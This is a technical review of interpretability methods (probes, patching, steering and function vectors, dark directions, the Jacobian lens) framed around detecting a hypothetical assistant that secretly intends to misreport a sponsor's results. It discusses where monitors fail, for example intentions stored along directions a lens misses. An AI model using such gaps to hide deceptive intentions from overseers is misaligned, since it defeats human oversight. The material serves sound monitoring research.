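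This is weaker evidence of causal activity than it looks, because $E$ measures a probe's output rather than what the model writes. Late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the divergence between the next-token distributions was only about $10^{-8}$. If the partner's level is barely decodable after layer 40, a last-layer probe for it is also unreliable.

The comparison across layers also has a problem. Adding the full difference at a position turns the vector there into the source's vector. The later this happens, the less computation remains to undo it, so $E$ would tend to rise with depth regardless of how the two conversations differed. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this rise, but they do not come from another conversation. Patching between conversations that differed only in topic would be a better check.

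In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves, unlike in "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. The model picked the right person in "promised" sentences only 25 percent of the time, although a linear probe reached 90 percent. When the researchers pushed the activations both ways along the probe's direction, at strengths up to 5, none of the 32 answers they were trying to flip changed.

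They then replaced the whole vectors at the two names and the verb with vectors from another sentence. Any swap disturbs the model, so they compared donor sentences the model had got right with donors it had got wrong. At layer 26, vectors from the donors it had got right corrected the answer 37 percentage points more often. The probe had worked best ten layers earlier, at layer 16. In two models without instruction tuning, by contrast, the swap worked best at or near the probe's best layer.

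Lu and colleagues conclude that the output uses a different direction from the probe's, but their results allow other explanations. They took the steering direction from the probe's best layer, while the patch worked best ten layers later, so both the layer and the method changed. The small model's probe also did badly on sentences whose verbs were missing from its training data. It may have learned particular verbs instead of who leaves, and steering along a direction for "promised" probably wouldn't correct anything. The patching result is also noisy. The benchmark has only 24 sentences of this type, and the advantage of the right donors was −5 points at layer 20.

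### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a setting closer to the misreporting assistant. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly and asked it whether factual statements were true. An existing probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction at layer 20 changed the model's answer on 18.1 percent of statements, so the direction affects behavior. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the direction cause this effect.

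They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe, and by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

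Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The probe's score shifted by 24 percent when the probe-only features were removed, but by 5 percent when the shared ones were. A monitor built on this probe could therefore show a large change in its score while the model's behavior stayed almost the same. The separation is incomplete, though, because 6 percent is well above the random rate. The gap also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, with rates of 12.2 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones.

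Showing that a state is causally active establishes little about deception. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features influence which word the model chooses, but removing them did not make it more honest.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A patch can produce the right behavior by a route that the model never takes on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden numbers that copies its input to its output:

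$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first number is *causally disconnected* because changing it never affects the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. The third carries the signal.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. This direction mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one and leaves out the number that carries the signal. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along it, so the patched state is

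$$(1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (3,2,1),$$

and the output is $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly what replacing the third number would have achieved. The disconnected number supplied a difference between the runs, and the dormant number turned it into an effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave the model sentences about John and Mary ending in "John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model prefer "John". The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Replacing the MLP's entire activation with the donor's slightly increased the preference for the right name.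 Patching worked much better in the residual stream, where they trained a direction the same way. There, the full direction, the trimmed direction and the entire activation each made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these effects are a normal part of how networks represent information. They apply the trimming test to the toy network's third number, which does carry the signal. Trimming its direction, $(0,0,1)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the trimmed direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

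That result depends on using the trimmed vector at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the trimmed vector to that length gives 5. But trimming the misleading direction leaves a vector along the same line, which also gives 5, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which direction counts as faithful here depends on the choice of coordinates.

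The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share this task, so changing one can shift the odds considerably without changing the predicted name. On either view, the patch is not evidence that the MLP ordinarily carries the information, because replacing the MLP's whole activation did not have the same effect.

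This comparison with a whole-state patch is a useful control, but its results need careful interpretation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the full patch at its site. It also shows that checking the size of a change is not enough, because a patch along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never longer than the full difference between two natural states.

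The problem is visible in the toy network, where no input produces a state with 2 in the middle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathway* for any component that is inactive on natural states but becomes active under an intervention. It also points out that leaving the natural range can be harmless. A researcher therefore has to find out whether the unnatural part of the state caused the result.

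*Clamping* tests this by repeating the intervention while forcing units in later layers to stay within the range they take in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the effect disappears. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports a test on language models with planted hidden pathways, so the correct answers were known. Clamping separated successes that relied on a planted pathway from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, provided the pathway drove individual units outside their normal range. The paper also reports that methods which train a direction to produce a desired output tend to find directions that work through these pathways. On one task, 81 to 100 percent of the successes of one such method came mainly through them.

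### Different vectors with the same effect

A further problem with steering is that many different vectors may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ at a layer changes the output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the scores are to that layer. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

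$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and the two vectors steer equally well. There are infinitely many such alternatives if there is one.

The argument is correct, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The experiments also don't show that such a $v_0$ exists for real prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models toward traits such as formality and found that adding random perpendicular vectors hardly changed the trait scores, which came from a classifier of the text. The vectors were equivalent by that measure, but they did change the model's output scores. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved the output scores by 113 units, and adding a perpendicular vector moved them by another 118.

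In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B point in opposing directions (cosine −0.54), yet steering with either led to similar sentiment scores. This would also happen if neither vector had much effect. Comparing each vector's scores with those from an unsteered run and from the reversed vector would help show whether that is the case.

Walsh and Barkett (2026) ran that kind of check in *Representation Without Control*. Gemma 3 4B has a readable direction for whether a gambler's gain or loss is final or still open, a distinction that affects how much people bet. Steering either way along this direction raised the model's average wager, by 7 francs one way and 12 the other, on a scale up to 1,000. The median change was zero both times. A researcher who steered only one way could have reported either increase as a small success.

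The weaker result, that different vectors can have similar effects on behavior, still matters for *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. If a reader detects nothing in a function vector, one possible reason is that the vector contains a large component that changes the reader's output but does not affect later layers.

### What would count as active and unreadable

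To show that the assistant's decision to misreport is causally active but unreadable at, say, layer 16, a researcher would need four results from the same position and the same kind of runs:

- Replacing the state in an honest run with one from a matched dishonest run produces the false figure, and the opposite swap restores the true one.
- Donor runs that differ in some other way do not have this effect, and neither do random changes of the same size.
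- The effect remains when later units are clamped to their natural range.
- A reader trained on plenty of these activations, with the misreporting itself as the label, does no better on new runs than it does with control labels.

The two swaps test sufficiency and necessity with states that the model produces itself, so they are better evidence of ordinary use than an added vector. The donor run has to match the honest run closely, because a whole-state patch copies everything at that position. If the two prompts name different sponsors, the swap may only give the assistant information about a different sponsor. If the opposite swap fails, the model may still be using the decision but have a second copy elsewhere, as with $\max(y_1, y_2)$. The researcher would then have to swap several positions at once.

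The fourth result holds only for the probe the researcher tried. In the earlier toy case where $s = ab$, the state passes all four tests when the probe is linear, but a small nonlinear probe reads it perfectly. Of the experiments above, the one on middle-layer tokens in the counting model comes closest to the full pattern, with swaps that work in both directions. But Huang and Chang used only linear probes, and trained them to predict the exact count, although the tokens seem to carry something less precise.

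## Vectors that steer a model though its output layer cannot read them

Given the text "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a language model will probably continue with "Nairobi" because it infers the task from the examples. Researchers can extract a *function vector* from the model's activations on such prompts and add it to a run without examples, and the model then names capitals there too. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that these vectors can work even when the logit lens does not find the right answer at any layer. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector and looked for the answer, not the task. The result therefore supports the claim that a vector can steer a model to an answer the lens did not find without it, but does not directly show that the state driving the behavior is unreadable at the output.

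### The function-vector study

Nadaf used 12 short tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, past tense or first letter, a country's capital, or an object's color. Each task had eight templates, ranging from "The capital of {X} is" to "capital({X}) =". The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Testing each task on all six models gave 72 cases.

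The function vector at layer $\ell$ is a difference of two averages:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{bare}}\big].$$

The first average is over 15 prompts that put five worked examples before the question, and the second is over the same 15 questions without examples. Both use the activation at the last token. Nadaf then added $\alpha v_\ell$ at the last token of new prompts without examples, tried every layer and strengths from 0.5 to 5, and kept the best result. Nadaf counted the model as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five.

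The logit lens was applied to prompts with nothing added. It succeeded on a case if its ten highest-ranked tokens at its best layer included the first token of the answer on more than 10 percent of prompts. Steering succeeded if its accuracy was above 10 percent.

Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens could see the answer but steering failed. The opposite was more common:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
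|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The most striking of the ten is the capitals task on the base version of Llama. With the best template, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the lens did not exceed 5.6 percent at any of the 32 layers. In the cases Nadaf highlights, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, and the lens could read answers only at layers 28 to 32. Across all tasks the separation was smaller, with a median gap of 12 layers between steering and reading. The best steering layer averaged 11 to 13 in Llama and Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma.

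Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the vectors themselves. The past-tense vector steers with over 90 percent accuracy, but its top tokens are fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Depending on the model, only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that a function vector holds an instruction for later layers to carry out, not the result of the computation.

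### Checks with stronger readers

Nadaf repeated the test with a simplified tuned lens, which only rescales each coordinate and adds an offset:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. It failed in 13 of 14 cases where steering had worked and the logit lens had not.

This failure is weaker evidence because the correction cannot rotate the activations, although Nadaf argues that this limitation makes the evidence especially strong. A more powerful method might still succeed. In the earlier toy model, the full tuned lens recovered the intention to misreport by moving it from coordinate $y$ into $x$, which rescaling cannot do.

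The tuned-lens check covers 14 cases, although the table above has only ten. Both counts start from the same 68 cases in which steering succeeded, so the difference must come from how Nadaf scored the lens. The likely cause is the task of rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. For the table, Nadaf counted the lens as correct on this task if it favored the right polarity. The tuned-lens check seems to have required the right first token, since Nadaf lists the task among the gaps for Gemma Instruct even though its polarity score for that model is 100 percent. If four models each had one such case, that would account for the four extra cases, and 9 of the original 10 gaps would have survived the check.

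Small neural networks trained on the activations did better than the logit lens. Nadaf trained one for each task at every second layer, along with a control network trained on shuffled answers, and tested them on words they had not seen. The networks trained on the real answers closed five of the ten gaps. The clearest case was first letters in Gemma Instruct, where the right letter was in the network's top ten 91 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the control and 8 percent for the logit lens.

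Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them are the color task, where the test could hardly have given another result. The task has about eight possible answers, so a list of ten guesses can contain them all, and the real and control networks both scored above 80 percent. The remaining two cases are synonyms in Mistral Instruct and first letters in base Llama.

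The network also did poorly on tasks with many different answers. In base Gemma, it never found the capital, while the logit lens found it 93 percent of the time. In base Llama, it found 6 percent of past tenses, compared with 68 percent for the lens. It was trained on about 70 words per task, so the correct answer for a new word had usually not appeared in its training. When a network trained this way misses an answer, that is weak evidence that the information is absent.

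### What the lens was looking for

Applied after the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output. It finds few capitals in base Llama because the model rarely names them without the vector, doing so on only 8 percent of bare prompts. The lens's 5.6 percent is therefore close to what the model would have done. The 88 percent comes from a different run, in which the researcher had changed the activations.

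The two scores also measure different things. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation, while the lens must find the answer's first token at one position. This difference matters most for first letters in Llama Instruct, because a single letter can easily appear by accident in three tokens of text. That task has the largest gap in the study, with 96 percent for steering and 5 percent for the lens.

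In a follow-up, Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs. In Mistral Instruct, steering raised the lens's score for colors from 1 to 92 percent. In base Llama, the score for capitals stayed below 8 percent at every later layer. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer in a form the unembedding can read, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or MLPs without writing the answer in that form.

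The Llama result is doubtful. The later layers include the last one, where the lens and the output are the same. If the steering was as strong as in the main experiment, the model went on to name most capitals, but the capital was rarely among its ten most likely next tokens. Either the model wrote something else first, or the lens test used the wrong token, such as "Paris" without its leading space. In both cases, the low score comes from the scoring method, not from a hidden answer. The difference between model families is also inconsistent, because the score for capitals rose by only 8 percentage points in Mistral Instruct too.

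The count of ten against three depends on how steering success is measured. Nadaf defines it by the average over the eight templates, but the published counts match the best template for each task. Applying the stated rule to the averages in the appendix gives nine cases that are steerable but not decodable and eight that are decodable but not steerable. Three of those eight are from the sentiment task, where guessing between two polarities would give about 50 percent, far above the 10 percent threshold. Without that task, the count is nine against five. Nadaf's broader statement that steering does at least as well as the lens for every task on every model also has exceptions. In base Mistral, for instance, the lens found every Spanish translation and steering produced 92 percent of them.

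### Detecting the vector itself

A monitor for steering would look for the vector, not for the answer. This should be easy for anyone who has the vector. With $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$ as the direction of length 1, adding the vector changes the activation's position along it by

$$u\cdot(h+\alpha v) - u\cdot h = \alpha\lVert v\rVert.$$

In base Llama, the vectors had an average length of 20.5. If ordinary activations varied along a vector's direction with a standard deviation of 5, adding the vector once would shift a run's activations by about four standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the steered and unsteered averages would then misclassify about 2 percent of each group. Nadaf didn't measure this spread, so the error rate is only an illustration.

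The same applies to natural runs. Because $v$ is the difference between the two averages, prompts with worked examples lie further along $u$ than bare prompts by exactly $\lVert v\rVert$ on average. If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance in all directions, $u$ is the best direction for a linear classifier. A function vector is thus closely related to a linear probe, and it would be surprising if a probe could not detect it.

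A detector of this kind may respond to any examples in the prompt, whatever the task, because its vector came from contrasting prompts with and without examples. It may also miss a different vector that has the same effect.

Research on decoding the task itself is more encouraging. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) used how clearly a language model's activations separate tasks as a measure of how well the tasks can be decoded, and found that task vectors steered the model better when the separation was clearer. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that, in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, a linear decoder could use the task vector to identify which source had generated a sequence.

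The best-supported part of Nadaf's study is the projection of the vectors through the unembedding. At least in these models, the output layer is a poor tool for reading instructions to compute something. An instruction to name capitals doesn't have to resemble the word "Paris", because later layers can combine it with the country, France, to produce "Paris". But this varies by model. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that in earlier work, especially on GPT-J, the top tokens for a task vector often belonged to the task's set of possible answers.

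In the misreporting assistant, a state amounting to "inflate the result" could therefore be active at layer 6 while neither "84" nor "inflate" ranks near the top of the logit lens. A probe trained on examples of inflated results might still detect that state.

### Directions that the output layer barely uses

A function vector is something a researcher adds. Models also produce states of their own that the unembedding hardly registers, and some of these affect behavior. To find them, write the unembedding as a matrix $W$ that turns an activation $h$ into scores $Wh$, and take its singular value decomposition:

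$$W = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \lVert Wh\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot h)^2.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the scores respond to movement along $v_i$. Moving an activation by 3 units along a direction with $\sigma = 40$ moves the score vector a distance of 120, compared with 1.5 for the same movement along a direction with $\sigma = 0.5$.

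The *dark space* consists of the directions with the smallest singular values. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest 5 percent, which is 205 of 4,096 directions in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like the activity in motor cortex that leaves the muscles still, a change in this space has little direct effect on the output, but the effect is not zero. By the last layer in Qwen, the dark part makes up 77 percent of the activation's length and contributes 11 percent of the score vector's length. In Llama, the figures are 58 and 25 percent.

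Earlier work had tied this space mainly to the first token of a text, which many attention heads attend to when there is nothing to retrieve. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore left the first token alone and tested the others. They first tested copying by giving the models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64, a pattern that models normally continue almost without error. In four consecutive layers, they replaced the dark part of each activation with the dark part from another sequence at the same position. Copying accuracy fell almost to zero over a wide range of layers in Qwen, and dropped less in Llama.

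The second experiment used texts that contradict what the model has learned. Each passage in the NQ-Swap dataset contains a false statement. For example, a passage about *Crocodile Dundee* names Gyanendra of Nepal as the film's star instead of Paul Hogan. A model that relies on the passage should assign a higher probability to the false name than to the true one. Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the dark parts among the tokens of each text at layers 20 to 23 and rescaled each vector to its original length. They also ran the test on ConflictQA, another dataset of false passages, and on yes-no questions that a model has to answer from memory.

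Any large disturbance might make a model worse at using a passage. As a control, they therefore shuffled directions from the middle of the singular value spectrum, using just enough of them to raise the model's prediction error on ordinary text by the same amount as the original intervention.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
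| Qwen, passage answer (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, passage answer (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, facts about cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama, passage answer (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama, passage answer (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama, facts about cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each number is the share of examples in which the model gave the passage's answer, or the correct fact, a higher probability than the alternative. In Qwen, shuffling the dark directions nearly eliminated the preference for the passage and left memory intact. The control had roughly the opposite effect. Llama showed the same pattern more weakly.

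The control matches the overall damage but not the number of directions. In Qwen, it took 2,648 middle directions to harm ordinary prediction as much as the 205 dark ones did, so the result is less likely to come from simply disturbing more of the activation. The effect also grew steadily with the number of dark directions. On NQ-Swap, shuffling 32 of them lowered Qwen's preference to 0.76, shuffling 64 lowered it to 0.63, and shuffling 128 to 0.37.

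Shuffling still creates combinations that no text would produce, and these could activate a dormant pathway. A gentler test by Kuleshova and colleagues supports the result. When they enlarged the dark part of each activation relative to the rest, both models relied more on the passage, and when they shrank it, both relied less. In Llama, the gain in reliance was largest at a small enlargement and declined beyond that.

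It is less clear what the dark directions contain. On NQ-Swap, shuffling them made the memorized answer more likely, but it did the same for an unrelated wrong name, so Qwen did not switch from using the passage to recalling the memorized answer. It seems to have lost access to the passage and defaulted to any plausible answer. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that information in the dark space guides attention heads, but they haven't traced how.

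Although the unembedding barely registers this space, another reader can measure it with a fixed formula. Kuleshova and colleagues compute the dark share of each activation,

$$\mathrm{DMR}(h) = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{dark}}\,h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $P_{\text{dark}}$ keeps only the dark part. A low share suggests that the model is not relying on its source, so they used it to detect answers that the source does not support. For questions answered by Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.77. An equal number of middle or random directions gave results near chance. The method trains no probe, though it does use labeled data to choose the layer and the number of directions. An AUROC of 0.77 is modest, and the share indicates only how much a model is using its source, not what it has taken from it.

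### Neurons that regulate confidence

In some models, the weakest directions of the unembedding also control how confident the model is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies *entropy neurons*, which sit in the last MLP layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights, yet when those weights are projected through the unembedding, they barely favor any token over another. Training penalizes large weights, so the neurons must do something useful.

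Some neurons affect the output through the normalization just before the unembedding. This step divides the vector by roughly its length. If a neuron adds length in directions that the unembedding ignores, the division shrinks the rest of the vector, and all the token scores move closer together.

Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and a neuron adds 4 units in a perpendicular direction that does not affect them. The total length rises from 3 to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so every score falls to three-fifths of its former value. If two tokens had scores of 5 and 0, they now have 3 and 0. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls from 99.3 to 95.3 percent.

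Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average value, once letting the normalization scale change and once freezing it. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, it removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's prediction error, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, up to LLaMA2 7B.

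When a passage of 100 tokens occurs twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident the second time. One of these neurons reduces that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above its usual level, the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron slightly increases the model's prediction error when the prediction is right, but prevents large errors when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

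The logit lens can partly detect this effect because it applies the same normalization. It would show the flatter probabilities but not the neuron that causes them. A sparse autoencoder can find the signal itself. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined one for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and found a pair of features that closely tracks the entropy of the model's output. The pair aligns with the ten weakest directions of the unembedding. Removing it lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank when they froze the normalization. The autoencoder learned these features without any labels for uncertainty.

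### Learning to read out

A state can also hold information that the unembedding doesn't show because the unembedding has not yet learned to use it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed this process in the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. One test used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are" and not "is". The model gets this right if the margin

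$$m = h\cdot(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

is positive, where $h$ is the last activation and each $w$ is a token's direction in the unembedding.

Suppose $h = (-1, s)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one. If the difference between the two token directions is $(1, 0)$, the margin is $-1$ for every prompt, so the model always outputs "is", which is correct half the time. If the difference changes to $(0, 1)$, the margin equals $s$ and every answer is correct. The activations have not changed, and a linear probe on the second coordinate would have classified every subject correctly from the start.

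In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found such a gap at training step 512 of 143,000. A probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was at chance. Unlike in the toy example, turning the unembedding was not enough to close the gap. None of the unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the same activations, so the activations had to change too.

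For prediction in general, Pythia-1B's unembedding clearly lagged behind its activations early in training. Applying the unembedding from step 1,000 to the activations from step 256 lowered the prediction error by 1.5 nats, so the correct token typically received about 4.5 times as much probability.

He and colleagues then trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the models' outputs caught up with what a probe could read, with little effect on the models' final quality. But an early probe result may not reflect learning. On a task about which of two people receives an object, a probe reached 93 percent on Pythia-6.9B before the model was trained, presumably because even a random network passes on much of its input.

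A likely reason function vectors are unreadable in finished models is that training adjusts the unembedding to the activations that reach it after the last layer. Training doesn't require the unembedding to decode an instruction at layer 6 that later layers will already have carried out. A delay in learning can't explain the unreadability, because the unembedding in Pythia reorganizes between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, and on several tasks the outputs then catch up with the probes.

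## What a vocabulary readout corrected for depth shows and misses

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It can find information along directions that both the logit lens and Nadaf's simplified tuned lens miss. Like them, it produces a ranked list of words, but its ranking is based on which directions at each layer make the model more likely to output a given word later. The paper found that the lens reveals many reasoning steps that a model never writes down, but misses some information that guides the model's behavior.

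### How the Jacobian lens works

Adding a very small vector to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at later positions $t'$. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives that converts the added vector into this shift. Applying the unembedding to the shift gives the approximate change in every token's score.

This matrix differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions in a thousand prompts of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

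$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the result is one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix per layer. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and passes the result to the model's own output layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

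Here norm is the model's usual normalization, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Averaging keeps the effects that a direction has in most contexts and cancels those that depend on the particular prompt. In the first of the earlier toy models, the assistant's intention is stored in $y$, and a later layer adds $2y$ to $x$, which decides the report. A small increase in $y$ raises the final $x$ by twice as much in every run, so the averaged Jacobian contains this factor of 2. For an assistant that intends to misreport, the lens computes $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$ and correctly returns 84.

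In the second toy model, the assistant misreports when the sponsor's system has lost, and its intention is the product $ab$. A small increase in $a$ raises the final $x$ if system B won and lowers it by the same amount if system A won. If each system wins half the time, the two effects cancel, and the lens returns 71 in every run, as the logit lens did.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the lens as favoring directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts and later positions. Such a direction may account for almost none of the variation in the activations, or for nearly all of it.

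A monitor could therefore miss an intention that the model stores along an unusual direction. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He expects models to use a consistent direction for a concept that many circuits write and read, but says a concept passed between just two circuits may not have one. If a single circuit in the misreporting assistant handled "inflate this client's results", a thousand prompts of ordinary text would probably never activate that circuit.

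The tuned lens also corrects for depth, but unlike the Jacobian lens, it needs training. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which extends the Jacobian lens to Mamba models, which are not transformers, describes the lens as coming from derivatives rather than a supervised decoder. Nanda explains that this matters because a correction trained on the final predictions also learns to guess what later layers will compute, while a derivative measures only what a slight change in the current state would do.

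In one test by Gurnee and colleagues, the prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of their tests, to identify Mars and then name its color. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, and the logit lens showed only meaningless fragments before 58%. In all six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step most reliably. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that matters little for a monitor meant to detect a decision about a later sentence.

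The method needs little data or compute. Ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses, and Nanda's team built a version for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors. The best way to average is less settled. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions account for much of the Jacobian's size. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out.

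### The J-space and its three bands

The lens assigns each token a direction at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Like the unembedding's directions, these can span the whole activation space, so any activation could be written as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums of a small number of token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

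The J-space part accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. It has more influence than this suggests, because in the middle layers the next MLP amplifies token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. About 25 directions are active at a typical position. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that several of these directions may describe the same object or scene. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the lens at a time.

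Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into three bands:

| Band | Layers | What the lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 0 to about 38 | mostly noise |
| Workspace | about 38 to 92 | concepts that persist over several tokens |
| Motor | about 92 to 100 | the next token |

The noise in the first band could mean that these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there. An experiment that did not use the lens suggests that something does change around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the mixture. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. But the experiment does not show that the earlier layers contain no intentions.

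The name "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many brain processes share a small store of information. The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that a theory built only on what a system can report would be trivial. Monitoring does not depend on that dispute, but the lens is designed to find reportable states, so we learn little from its success about how much else the model holds.

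### Unspoken steps that the lens can read

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider and recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear in the lens at middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used it by exchanging it for "ant". With the two token directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the swap is

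$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad \tilde h = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the amount of each direction in $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 and 5 after the swap. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. The model then answered "6" instead of "8".

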